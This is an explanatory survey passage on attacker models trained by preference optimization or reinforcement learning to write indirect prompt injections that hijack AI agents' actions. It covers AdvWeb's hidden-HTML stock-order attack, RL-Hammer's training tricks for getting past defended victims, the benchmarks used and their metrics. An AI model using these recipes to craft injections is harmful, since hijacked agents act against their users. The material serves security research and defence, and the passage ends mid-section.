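# Attacker models trained by preference optimization or reinforcement learning to hijack AI agents' actions

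## What does it mean to train a model to hijack an agent's action?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to read email, browse websites, move money or edit files on a user's behalf. The attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, a product review or a calendar entry, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. People wrote most known injections, but since 2024 researchers have also trained language models to write them. The training signal is whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted. A language model whose weights were trained for this purpose is an attacker model. The victim agent is the system it attacks, which consists of another model, its tools and the software around it.

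Agents usually run in a loop. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, describe the common pattern, known as ReAct. The model receives a system message that sets out its role and tools, followed by the user's task. It reasons about what to do, calls a tool with some arguments, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has finished. The software joins the system message, the user's request and the tool results into one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), with short markers between the parts. This is a weakness because nothing in the model's architecture separates the user's request from a sentence in a stranger's email to the user.

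In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker controls neither the user's request nor the system message. This differs from jailbreaking, the better-studied attack in which users themselves try to get prohibited content out of a model.

*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a method first called AdvWeb, uses a stock purchase as its running example. A user asks a web agent to buy one share of Microsoft. On the trading site, the agent's next step should be to type "Microsoft" into the box for the stock's name. Xu and colleagues write such a step as a triplet $(o, r, e)$: an operation (type), an argument (Microsoft) and an element of the page (the box). Someone who can edit the page's HTML, perhaps a dishonest developer or the supplier of a contaminated software library, adds text in a field that browsers do not display. The agent reads the text and types "NVIDIA" instead.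 Only the argument has changed, so the page looks normal to the user while the order is for the wrong company. The altered triplet is the target action, meaning the specific click, typed entry or tool call, with its arguments, that the attacker wants. For an agent that handles email, the target action might be a call to the sending tool with a particular recipient and text.

### Why an action is harder to force than a reply

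A jailbreak succeeds when the model's text is compliant enough, which is a matter of degree. Jailbreak optimizers exploit this by raising the probability that the reply opens with an agreeable phrase. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) points out that this method fits agents only loosely. An agent has to pick the right tool and fill in every argument correctly, and making it more likely to agree does not necessarily make the correct call more likely. If the agent accepts the injected instruction but emails the wrong address, the attack fails.

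An attack can fail because its instruction leaves out a necessary detail. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft attacker instructions for their benchmark, *InjecAgent*, and about 30% of the drafts lacked a parameter that the tool required. One told the agent to sell 50 units of Bitcoin without naming the currency to sell for, so the agent would have had to stop and ask. Zhan and colleagues fixed these drafts by hand, because such failures don't show whether an agent can resist an attack.

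An agent may fail to achieve an attacker's goal even when it fully obeys the attacker. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) took attacker goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark with many tools and multi-step tasks, and gave them to agents as if they were user requests. GPT-4o carried out 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. Wen and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds for an attack on the same goals, which seems reasonable as a rule of thumb. An attack with a 40% success rate can therefore be close to total control of an agent that often fails at such tasks.

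The attacker also usually receives only a success or failure signal. A call with one wrong digit in the account number scores the same zero as an injection that the agent ignored. OpenAI, explaining why it trained its automated attacker by reinforcement learning, adds that realistic goals such as a bank transaction take many steps, so the signal is delayed as well as rare. When almost every attempt scores zero, the attacker has little to learn from. This problem is called reward sparsity, and much of the technical work on attacker models consists of ways around it.

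### The common objective

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, state the training problem in a form that covers most of this work. With slightly simplified symbols it reads:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(u,\,c,\,g)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{E}_{\,p\,\sim\,\pi_\phi(\cdot\,\mid\,u,\,c,\,g)}\Big[\, r\big(M(u,\; c\oplus p),\; g\big)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is the user's task, $c$ is the content the agent will read, $g$ is the attacker's goal, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a training set of such combinations. The attacker model $\pi_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, writes an injection $p$, and $c\oplus p$ is the content with the injection placed in it. The victim agent $M$ runs on this content, and $r$ is 1 if the agent does what $g$ describes and 0 if it does not. Training adjusts $\phi$ to raise the average of $r$ over the combinations in $\mathcal{D}$ and the attacker model's random sampling.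 The victim's weights stay fixed.

Averaging over user tasks matters because an attacker who leaves text on a web page rarely knows what the next visitor's agent will be doing there. Methods differ in what they give the attacker model as input. The model that Wen and colleagues train receives only the attacker's goal, which it rephrases. The one in *AdvAgent* receives the page's HTML, and the one in *Learning to Inject* receives both the goal and the user's task. The training algorithms also differ. AdvWeb pursues the objective indirectly, using direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer successful injections over failed ones. Later systems mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each injection against others written for the same input.

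### Searching for one string at a time

The older approach is per-instance string optimization, which trains no attacker model across cases and searches afresh for each one. Hofer and colleagues write its objective as:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\; P_\theta\big(y^{*}\mid C(x,\,p)\big)$$

The attacker now searches for the string $p$ itself. The function $C$ places $p$ in the rest of the agent's context, $x$, and $y^{*}$ is the output the attacker wants from a victim with weights $\theta$. Each search produces a string for one user task and one goal, so a new case requires a new search. A trained attacker model can write an injection in a single pass for a case it has never seen, without further training.

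Gradient search is the white-box version, which needs the victim's weights. Its standard algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts from a run of arbitrary tokens and computes how changing each one would affect the likelihood of the desired output. It uses this to propose substitutions, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. In the version that Hofer and colleagues adapted for agents, the attacker's goal stays in plain words in the middle, with 15 adjustable tokens on either side, and the search runs for 800 steps with 256 candidates at each. They had to discard candidates that would split into different tokens when the agent's software read them back as text. They also found it better to optimize towards a sentence in which the agent agrees to the goal than towards the literal tool call, since the call's JSON syntax is long and fragile. GCG therefore uses agreement as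 a proxy for the action, with the mismatch described above. In the resulting strings, the instruction is readable but the tokens around it look random.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses tree search to find injections written in ordinary language. One language model proposes injections, the victim responds, and a second model grades the response. The search then branches out from the promising candidates and drops the rest. Its predecessor, PAIR, refines one attempt after another in a single conversation, without branching. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP from three starting points, with three new candidates per branch, at most eight survivors per round and a depth of five. The grader scores how inclined the agent seems to follow the injected goal from 1 to 10, so the search can compare attempts even when none has succeeded. The proposing model improves its attempts only by reading its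 earlier failures in the conversation. Its weights never change, so nothing it learns carries over to the next case.

Evolutionary search keeps its best candidates, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies, and replaces worse candidates with better ones. Chen and colleagues compare their method with two versions of this search. The simpler one randomly changes 30% of the best string so far and keeps the result if it scores higher. The other, from Nasr and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to write the mutations so that the variants remain readable. Nasr and colleagues had not released their code, so Chen and colleagues rebuilt this version from its published description, and the results for it depend on the accuracy of that reconstruction.

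TAP, PAIR and evolutionary search, like most trained attackers, need only black-box access, meaning that the attacker can query the victim and see some result, but not its weights or token probabilities. Black-box methods differ widely in how much they assume the attacker sees. In Hofer and colleagues' version of TAP, the proposing model sees the agent's entire reply and every resulting tool call. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker reads the victim's full output. *Learning to Inject* requires, at minimum, that the attacker know whether the injected action took place. For example, an attacker who told the agent to email them could find out by checking their inbox.

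The line between training and searching is not always clear. Hofer and colleagues also optimize universal strings, each tuned on 18 pairs of user task and attacker goal at once. AutoInject, the system in *Learning to Inject*, is a trained attacker in that it updates a model's weights, but it starts again from the original model for each pair, so it must repeat the computation every time, as a per-instance search does.

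### Three ways to check for a hijacked action

A rule sets the reward $r$ in the objective by scoring each run of the agent as 1 or 0. Work on attacker models has mainly used three such rules, each tied to a benchmark, and they differ widely in how much of a hijack they measure.

Mind2Web contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. *Synapse* (2023) describes the tasks as high-level goals, without step-by-step instructions, which an agent pursues by clicking, selecting and typing. Each task comes with a human demonstration, and the agent must predict one action at each step. A page can contain thousands of elements, so the original agent in *Mind2Web* (2023) filters them with a small model before a larger one chooses. SeeAct, introduced in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), instead looks at a screenshot, describes the next action in words, and then maps the description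 to an element in the HTML. Text hidden in the HTML doesn't appear in the screenshot, so it can affect the agent only at the mapping stage. Xu and colleagues attacked SeeAct on 440 Mind2Web tasks in finance, medicine, housing and cooking, using 240 for training and 200 for testing. They count an attack as successful when the agent's action at the attacked step is identical to the target triplet.

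This rule can undercount or overcount hijacks. *ScribeAgent* (2024), which tested a different web agent on Mind2Web, reports that exact matching marks an action as wrong when the agent picks a functionally identical element deeper in the page's structure, so some real hijacks could count as failures. Overcounting is the larger worry, because a match at one step shows only that the agent would have typed the wrong company's name, not that it would have completed the purchase. SeeAct finished only half of its tasks on live websites even when the evaluators supplied the mapping from words to page elements, and its developers found a marked gap between live and offline results. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the step-based measure as a limitation and attribute it to the state of web agents at the time.

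**A single tool-call decision.** InjecAgent combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker goals into 1,054 cases. Each case assumes that the agent has already called the tool the user needed and received a reply containing the injection. For the 30 goals that harm the user directly, such as unlocking a front door, the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is a call to the attacker's tool. The other 32 goals involve stealing data and take two steps, fetching the data and sending it off, with GPT-4 making up the tool's reply in between. The evaluators only parse the agent's output, so no door is actually unlocked and no data is actually sent. Wen and colleagues, whose parser also requires the correct parameters, used 510 cases, which is exactly 17 times 30 and suggests that they kept to the direct-harm goals. They describe the set-up as a kind of worst case for the defender, since the agent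 has only two tools to choose from, the one for the user's task and the attacker's.

**A verified change in the environment.** *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a stored state, such as an inbox, a calendar or a list of transactions, that the agent's tools can read and alter. The first release paired 97 user tasks with attacker goals to give 629 test cases, and later versions have more than 900. The agent must reach the poisoned content itself by choosing among all the tools in the environment, and some user tasks take up to 18 tool calls. A short program then inspects the state to check, for example, whether an email was sent or money was transferred. This test is the closest of the three to a real hijack. It is also the hardest for an attacker to pass, because an agent can follow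 the attacker's instructions and still get the details wrong.

A simpler alternative is to have another language model read the agent's reply and judge whether the attack worked. Debenedetti and colleagues rejected such judges for AgentDojo because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. Agents also sometimes say they will do things and then don't do them. Hofer and colleagues compared the verdicts of TAP's grader, GPT-5-mini, which sees only the agent's first response, with AgentDojo's state checks. Against an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the grader caught every successful attack, but only 52.3% of the attacks it judged successful had worked. Its overall accuracy was 53.1%, which together with the other two figures implies that it judged about 98% of all attacks successful. With GPT-5 as the victim, accuracy rose to 85.9%, largely because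 most attacks failed and the grader recognized the failures, but fewer than a third of the attacks it judged successful had worked.

A judge with that record can still help steer a search, as it does in TAP. But as the sole reward for an attacker model, it would reward attacks that only change what the victim says about as often as attacks that change what it does, and as a final score it would inflate the results. This distinction matters for *PISmith* because 13 of its benchmarks are question-answering, retrieval and long-document tasks on which GPT-4o-mini judges the victim's text. Only its InjecAgent and AgentDojo results concern hijacked actions.

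### The metrics

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the agent takes the target action, as judged by the benchmark's own check. The rate also depends on which runs are counted. Zhan and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent's output was malformed, reasoning that an agent too confused to act has not resisted the attack.

ASR@k counts a case as a success if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits an attacker who can plant many injections or keep trying. It is never lower than ASR@1, the average success rate for a single attempt, and the gap between the two shows how successes are spread across cases. On AgentDojo with GPT-5-nano as the victim, Yin and colleagues report an ASR@1 of 24% and an ASR@10 of 38% for their default attacker. If all cases were equally hard and the ten attempts independent, ASR@10 would be $1-0.76^{10}$, or about 94%. It is far lower because the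 attacker succeeds repeatedly on some cases and never on others. Hofer and colleagues use a related measure, Success@N, in which each of the $N$ attempts includes a fresh optimization run, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

Utility is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes. Researchers measure it without an attack to see how much a defence impairs the agent, and with one to see how much the attack disrupts the user's tasks. ASR can mislead on its own, because an agent that cannot reliably use its tools will also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. Hofer and colleagues suspect this is why Gemma3-4B, a small open model, resisted injections better than Qwen3-4B, since it was also worse at its ordinary tasks. Utility under attack also matters to the attacker, because a user who gets what they asked for has less reason to check what else the agent did.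 *Learning to Inject* therefore includes completion of the user's task in the reward when it assumes that the attacker can observe whether the task was completed.

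## How does AdvWeb learn from a web agent's successes and failures?

*AdvWeb* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first full method for training a language model to hijack a web agent's actions. It trained the model to write injections for web pages, using the agent's own behaviour to label which ones worked. Researchers had already trained models such as AdvPrompter and AmpleGCG to write jailbreaks, but those aimed at compliant replies rather than a chosen action. The preprint came out in October 2024. The same eight authors later renamed the method AdvAgent and published it under that name in July 2025 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

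### What the attacker can see and change

The attacker in AdvWeb can edit a page's HTML but has only black-box access to the agent. Xu and colleagues add two requirements. The edited page must look exactly like the original in a browser, which they write as $I(h)=I(h_{adv})$, where $I$ renders HTML as an image. The attacker must also be able to switch an injection to a new target by replacing a word or two, without getting more feedback from the agent.

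As in the stock purchase described earlier, the target action differs from the correct one only in its argument. In another example from the paper, a user asks for the side effects of Tylenol and the agent searches for those of aspirin. The agent was going to type something into the search box anyway, so the injection only has to change what it types. An attack on AgentDojo usually has to get the agent to make a tool call that the user's task did not require. AdvWeb's kind of hijack is therefore easier, which probably makes successes more common during training.

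Xu and colleagues narrow the problem further by fixing the form of the injection. They put it in an HTML attribute that browsers do not display, normally one that supplies labels to screen readers, so the page looks the same whatever the wording. The attacker model writes a template with a placeholder for the target, and ordinary code then fills in "NVIDIA" or "Apple". The injection always sits just after the element the agent is supposed to act on, which the researchers know from Mind2Web's human demonstrations. A real attacker would have to guess that element, and so guess roughly what the user came to the page to do. That is easy on an order form with a single box for the company's name, and much harder on a busy page where visitors do many different things.

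### From GPT-4's drafts to a trained attacker

GPT-4 first writes ten candidate injections for each training task. Its sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, is set to 1 so that the drafts differ. Xu and colleagues then place each draft in its page, run the victim agent, and compare the agent's action with the target triplet. An exact match counts as a success and anything else as a failure. They call the whole process reinforcement learning from AI feedback, although that term usually refers to feedback from a model that grades outputs, and here the feedback is the victim agent's action.

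The attacker model is Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. It first goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts its weights to make the successful drafts more likely. With $\phi$ again standing for the attacker model's weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\log \pi_\phi\big(p_i^{+}\mid h\big)$$

where $h$ is the page's HTML and $p_1^{+},\dots,p_{n_1}^{+}$ are the injections that worked on it. Minimizing this loss teaches Mistral to write the sort of thing that GPT-4 wrote when GPT-4 succeeded.

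A successful injection and a failed one can be nearly identical. Xu and colleagues show two injections that differ in one pronoun, only one of which hijacked the agent. Another pair differs by a single added word. A model trained to imitate only the successes learns mostly from the wording that the two versions share, and cannot learn that the pronoun mattered. The second stage of training uses the failures, which contain that information.

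### The DPO loss

The second stage is DPO. Its inventors meant it for pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. In AdvWeb, a pair consists of an injection that worked and one that failed on the same page. Xu and colleagues first freeze a copy of the fine-tuned model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and then train the attacker model to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_2}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(p_i^{+}\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p_i^{+}\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(p_j^{-}\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p_j^{-}\mid h)}\right)$$

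Each fraction compares how likely the model in training is to write an injection with how likely the reference model is to write it. The logarithm of the fraction is positive if the injection has become more likely, negative if it has become less likely and zero if its likelihood hasn't changed. The expression in the large brackets, the margin, is therefore positive when training has made the success $p_i^{+}$ more likely relative to the failure $p_j^{-}$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the margin to a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as that number approaches 1.

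A small calculation shows how this works for one pair. At the start the model and the reference are the same, so both log-ratios are 0, $\sigma(0)=0.5$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio of the successful injection is $+2$, which makes the model about 7.4 times as likely to write it as the reference is, and that of the failed one is $-1$, which makes it about 0.37 times as likely. With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.1, the margin is

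$$0.1\times\big(2-(-1)\big)=0.3$$

Then $\sigma(0.3)\approx 0.574$, and the loss has dropped to about 0.554.

Each pair affects training less as its margin grows. The slope of the loss is 0.5 at the start and about 0.43 at a margin of 0.3, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong. The parameter $\beta$ controls how far the model tends to drift from the reference. With a smaller $\beta$, the model has to change its probabilities more to gain the same margin.

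The margin depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of $-1$ and $-4$ also give a margin of 0.3, even though both the successful and the failed injection have become less likely. This is one reason to do the supervised stage first, since the successful injections then at least start DPO with a high probability. Xu and colleagues give a more general reason, that reinforcement learning is unstable and the supervised stage steadies it.

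As written, the formula sums over every pairing of a successful draft with a failed one for the same page. If six of GPT-4's ten drafts work and four fail, the page supplies 24 pairs. If all ten fail, it supplies no pairs and no examples for the supervised stage. If all ten succeed, it supplies supervised examples but no pairs. The method therefore needs a victim that GPT-4 can already hijack some of the time without training. GPT-4V evidently was one, though Xu and colleagues still describe positive feedback as sparse and cite this as a reason for choosing DPO.

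Both stages learn offline from the same fixed batch of about 2,400 drafts, ten for each of the 240 training tasks, which is complete before Mistral's training begins. The attacker model never tries its own injections on the victim during training, so if DPO moves it towards a phrasing that GPT-4 didn't draft, it gets no feedback on whether the new phrasing works. Xu and colleagues list this among their limitations and suggest that an attacker trained on live feedback might find deeper weaknesses.

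### Results on GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5

On the 200 test tasks, AdvWeb hijacked the attacked step in 97.5% of cases when SeeAct ran on GPT-4V and in 99.8% when it ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both are vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Four jailbreak methods adapted to the setting, including GCG, had a 0% success rate in every test.

The ablation measures how much DPO adds. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the attacker model succeeded in 69.5% of attacks on the GPT-4V agent, and adding DPO raised this to 97.5%. The gain was largest in cooking, from 49.2% to 98.0%. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the comparison of successes with failures, which fits the near-identical pairs described above. But the model with DPO also had more training, and the experiment doesn't show how much a longer supervised stage would have helped. Even without DPO, a small model trained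 to imitate GPT-4's better drafts could redirect this agent more than two times in three, so a large part of AdvWeb's success comes from how easy the agent was to hijack.

Xu and colleagues then took attacks that had worked against GPT-4V and changed one thing at a time, without retraining. The table shows these results and those of the main test, in percent.

| Domain | Main test | Target swapped | Different HTML attribute | Injection moved |
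|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 26.0 |
| Medicine | 94.4 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 82.0 |
| Housing | 97.6 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 88.0 |
| Cooking | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 88.0 |
| Mean | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 71.0 |

To swap the target, code replaces the name in the finished injection, say "NVIDIA" with "Apple", and the agent runs again. The attack still worked 98.5% of the time, and 100% of the time on Gemini 1.5. Xu and colleagues call the attack "controllable" in the paper's title because its target can be changed this way. An attacker who has one working injection for an order form can probably point it at another company without further queries. The test covers only injections that had already succeeded once, so the chance of hitting an arbitrary target on a new page is a little lower. Multiplying the mean success rates of the original and swapped attacks gives about 96%, if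 the swapped attacks are typical.

The last two columns are based on 50 successful attacks per domain, or 200 in total. There were also 200 test tasks, but the attack had failed on a few of them in the main test, so some of these successes must come from training tasks or from several injections for the same task. This hardly matters for comparing the columns, but it means they are not a clean test on unseen pages.

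In the ICML version, Xu and colleagues also test three prompt-based defences, which change the text the model receives but not its weights. The attack still succeeded in at least 88.8% of cases, and they conclude that such defences give only limited protection. Prompt-based defences take little effort to add and don't require control over the underlying model, so their weakness was a problem for anyone building on GPT-4V at the time. The result doesn't show how well the attack works on models trained to ignore injections.

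### How realistic is the attacker's access?

Moving the injection slightly, from just after the element the agent should use to just before it, weakened the attack far more than any other change. Success fell to 26% in finance but stayed above 80% in the other domains. Xu and colleagues present the average of 71% as a sign of robustness, which is hard to accept for finance, the domain of their own running example. The attacker model probably learned wording that suits one position. An attacker who knew in advance that the injection would sit elsewhere could train for that position, but one who could not control the position, or did not know which element the agent would use, should expect a success rate much lower than 97.5%.

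Access to the HTML is a larger assumption. Xu and colleagues defend it with two scenarios: the site developer is dishonest, or an honest developer unknowingly uses a contaminated software library. They cite the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, as evidence for the second scenario. They also argue that black-box access is realistic because most web agents run on proprietary models whose weights outsiders cannot see.

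The XZ case shows that attackers can get malicious code into software that many others depend on, although XZ is not a library for building web pages. The dishonest developer is less convincing, since someone who controls a trading site's code has more direct ways to steal from its customers. An injection would still give that developer one advantage, because the site would receive a normal-looking order from the customer's own agent.

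Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdInject* that earlier attacks on web agents rely on direct editing of HTML, knowledge of what the user wants and access to the agent's model, which attackers rarely have in practice. They cite AdvWeb as one of several such papers, but their detailed criticism is of three others. AdvWeb does require editing the HTML, though it never uses the model's parameters. It also depends partly on knowing the user's intent, because the attacker model reads only the page, but the position of the injection and the plausible wrong argument are both chosen according to the user's task.

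AdInject assumes a more limited attacker, who can only place an advert made of fixed text, images and links, and has no contact with the agent beforehand. AdvWeb could not train under these limits, because every training label comes from running the victim agent. An attacker could instead train on a private copy of the agent, but would need to know which model the victim uses, since injections that worked on GPT-4V mostly failed on Gemini 1.5. Wang and colleagues also doubt that hiding the injected text matters much, because nobody is looking at the page if people let agents work unsupervised.

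Agents clicked on the adverts more than 60% of the time in most of the settings that Wang and colleagues tried, which included agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The agents could often recover afterwards and finish the user's task. Clicking on an advert is a much less specific goal than entering a particular word in a particular box. AdInject shows that an attacker with very little access can distract an agent, but not whether such an attacker could control an action as precisely as AdvWeb does.

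### Newer victims

The developers of GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash have since replaced both models several times. In *Genesis*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) retested AdvAgent on newer models, as a baseline for their own attack, which builds a library of written strategies instead of training a model. They trained AdvAgent on 240 Mind2Web tasks from the same four domains and tested it on 600 others, again requiring an exact match with the target triplet. AdvAgent succeeded against SeeAct in 43.6% of cases with GPT-4o, 35.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.0% with GPT-5. The figures for WebExperT, another web agent, were 36.6%, 29.3% and 15.6%. These are ASR@10 values, so single attempts may well have succeeded less often.

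The drop from 97.5% is too steep to attribute to better models alone. GPT-4o came out only months after the version of GPT-4V that Xu and colleagues attacked, and Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the original victims, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from their reproduction. Like any team proposing a rival method, they also had an interest in a weak baseline. The decline from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is better evidence that newer models are harder to attack, because it appears within one experiment and across every attack tested. The success rate of their own method against SeeAct fell from 53.0% to 24.0%.

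Evidence on models from 2026 is only indirect. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried 140 hand-written injections on browser agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none succeeded. Forty of them changed the page's code, for example by rewriting labels or pre-filling fields, and these come closest to AdvWeb's kind of access. In a small separate test, Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its system prompt told it to follow any instructions it saw on the page. GPT-4V had failed to resist injection despite defensive prompts, so in both cases the model seems to have mattered more than the prompt.

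Saban did not run AdvWeb but suspects that injections from trained attackers would work better than hand-written ones, because the hand-written ones resemble examples that developers already train their models to reject. AdvWeb would have particular trouble gaining this advantage because its first drafts come from GPT-4, which has not been trained as an attacker. If all those drafts failed, as Saban's injections did, AdvWeb would have no successes to learn from, and neither fine-tuning nor DPO could start.

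## How does reinforcement learning train an attacker while it attacks?

In online reinforcement learning, the attacker model tries its own injections on the victim agent throughout training, which AdvWeb's attacker model never did. For each case, the attacker model writes several injections, the victim runs on each one, and a rule scores the runs. The training software then slightly adjusts the attacker model's weights before the next round, so that new injections are more likely to resemble those that just worked.

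An offline method such as AdvWeb can reuse the same labelled drafts repeatedly. Online training needs new drafts after each update, because the old injections are not quite what the updated model would write, so the victim has to keep running throughout training. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark whose injections adapt to each defence, notes that attackers of this kind adapt during training and afterwards write injections without further search.

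### Scoring attempts against each other

GRPO is the usual algorithm for this loop. Wen and colleagues chose it over its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and over DPO. PPO trains a second model to predict the expected reward, which they consider unstable and compute-intensive. DPO needs pairs of better and worse outputs, and they argue that reliable labels for adversarial prompts are hard to produce. Their objection to DPO is weaker, because AdvWeb got its labels by running the victim, just as GRPO gets its rewards.

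GRPO needs no prediction because it compares each attempt with others for the same input. The attacker model writes $K$ injections $p_1,\dots,p_K$, which earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$. In the version that Yin and colleagues give, the advantage of injection $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},\qquad \bar r=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}r_j,\qquad \sigma_r=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

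where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage tells the training software to make an injection more likely, and a negative one to make it less likely.

Take a group of eight attempts with one success. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125\times 0.875}\approx 0.331$, so

$$A_{\text{success}}=\frac{1-0.125}{0.331}\approx +2.65,\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=\frac{0-0.125}{0.331}\approx -0.38$$

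The advantages of the seven failures add up to the same size as the advantage of the one success, with the opposite sign. If four of the eight had worked, each success would have an advantage of $+1$ and each failure $-1$, so a success counts for more when it is rare.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the attacker model learns nothing from the eight victim runs. The same happens when all eight succeed, but then there is little left to learn. Sparse rewards make all-failure groups common in GRPO. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, about 92% of groups ($0.99^8$) contain no successes. With 32 attempts per group, the share falls to about 72%, but each group requires four times as many victim runs.

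The advantages enter an objective that training tries to raise:

$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|p_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|p_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_c,\,1+\epsilon_c)\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $|p_i|$ is the length of injection $i$ in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ of that injection under the current model, divided by its probability when the model generated the injection. The ratio starts at 1 and changes as the weights do.

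Clipping limits how much a single batch can change the attacker model, even when the batch includes a lucky success. If $\epsilon_c$ is 0.2, for example, making a token of the successful injection more likely raises the objective only until the token's probability ratio reaches 1.2. Making a token of a failed injection less likely raises the objective only until the ratio falls to 0.8.

The last term penalizes the model for drifting from the frozen starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

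GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an injection, so when an attempt succeeds, it reinforces the irrelevant words along with the ones that fooled the victim. Averaging out the irrelevant words takes many groups, whereas AdvWeb's near-identical pairs could isolate the effect of a single pronoun.

### RL-Hammer

In October 2025, Wen and colleagues published RL-Hammer, an attacker built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For each attacker goal, the model writes a strategy and then the injection. Training processes eight goals at a time, with eight attempts at each, and goes through InjecAgent's 310 training cases 40 times.

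Wen and colleagues describe their attacker as trained "from scratch", meaning without example attacks as warm-up data. AdvWeb warmed up on drafts from GPT-4, and Jailbreak-R1, an earlier jailbreak attacker trained with GRPO, began with a curated set of examples. The model that Wen and colleagues start from already writes fluent English and follows instructions, so it can produce readable injections.

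With plain GRPO, this model's ASR reached about 60% when the victim was also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It stayed near zero, even after long training, against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a Llama model trained with DPO to ignore injected instructions. Yin and colleagues later ran plain GRPO on InjecAgent and found a similar pattern. Its ASR@1 was 6% against Meta-SecAlign-8B, 11% against GPT-5-nano and 46% against GPT-4o-mini. The full RL-Hammer recipe reached 98%, 86% and 94% on the same three victims. Yin and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had no reason to overstate RL-Hammer's results.

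The recipe makes three changes, and the first removes the drift penalty. Developers normally include this penalty so that a model keeps its general abilities while it learns something new. An attacker model doesn't need those abilities, so Wen and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, $\beta_{\text{KL}}$, to zero. In their ablation, the attacker earned nearly perfect rewards at zero and noticeably lower ones at just 0.01. Removing the penalty also saves memory and time, because the reference model no longer has to run at every step. The injections stayed readable without the penalty.

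Dropping the penalty may not work for every attacker. Chen and colleagues keep it in AutoInject, with a coefficient of 1.0 for most victims and 0.1 for two small open models, and credit it with stabilizing training. AutoInject trains a much smaller model for a few steps on a single case, so it may be harder to recover from one bad update. Neither team tested its choice in the other's setting.

### Training on an easy victim and a hard one together

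Adding a second victim is the change that deals most directly with reward sparsity. Wen and colleagues run every injection on both a weak model and a strong one from the start of training, so a strategy that works on both earns extra reward as soon as it appears. They do this because an attacker partway through training on the weak victim occasionally found strategies that also worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B. Training on the weak model first and then the strong one failed. An attacker trained on a weak Llama victim still earned almost nothing from GPT-4o, even when training continued on GPT-4o itself, which they attribute to overfitting to the weak victim.

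The reward depends on which victims the injection hijacks:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both victims hijacked | 1 |
| Only the hard victim | $\alpha$ |
| Only the easy victim | $1-\alpha$ |
| Neither | 0 |

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the reward is simply the fraction of victims hijacked.

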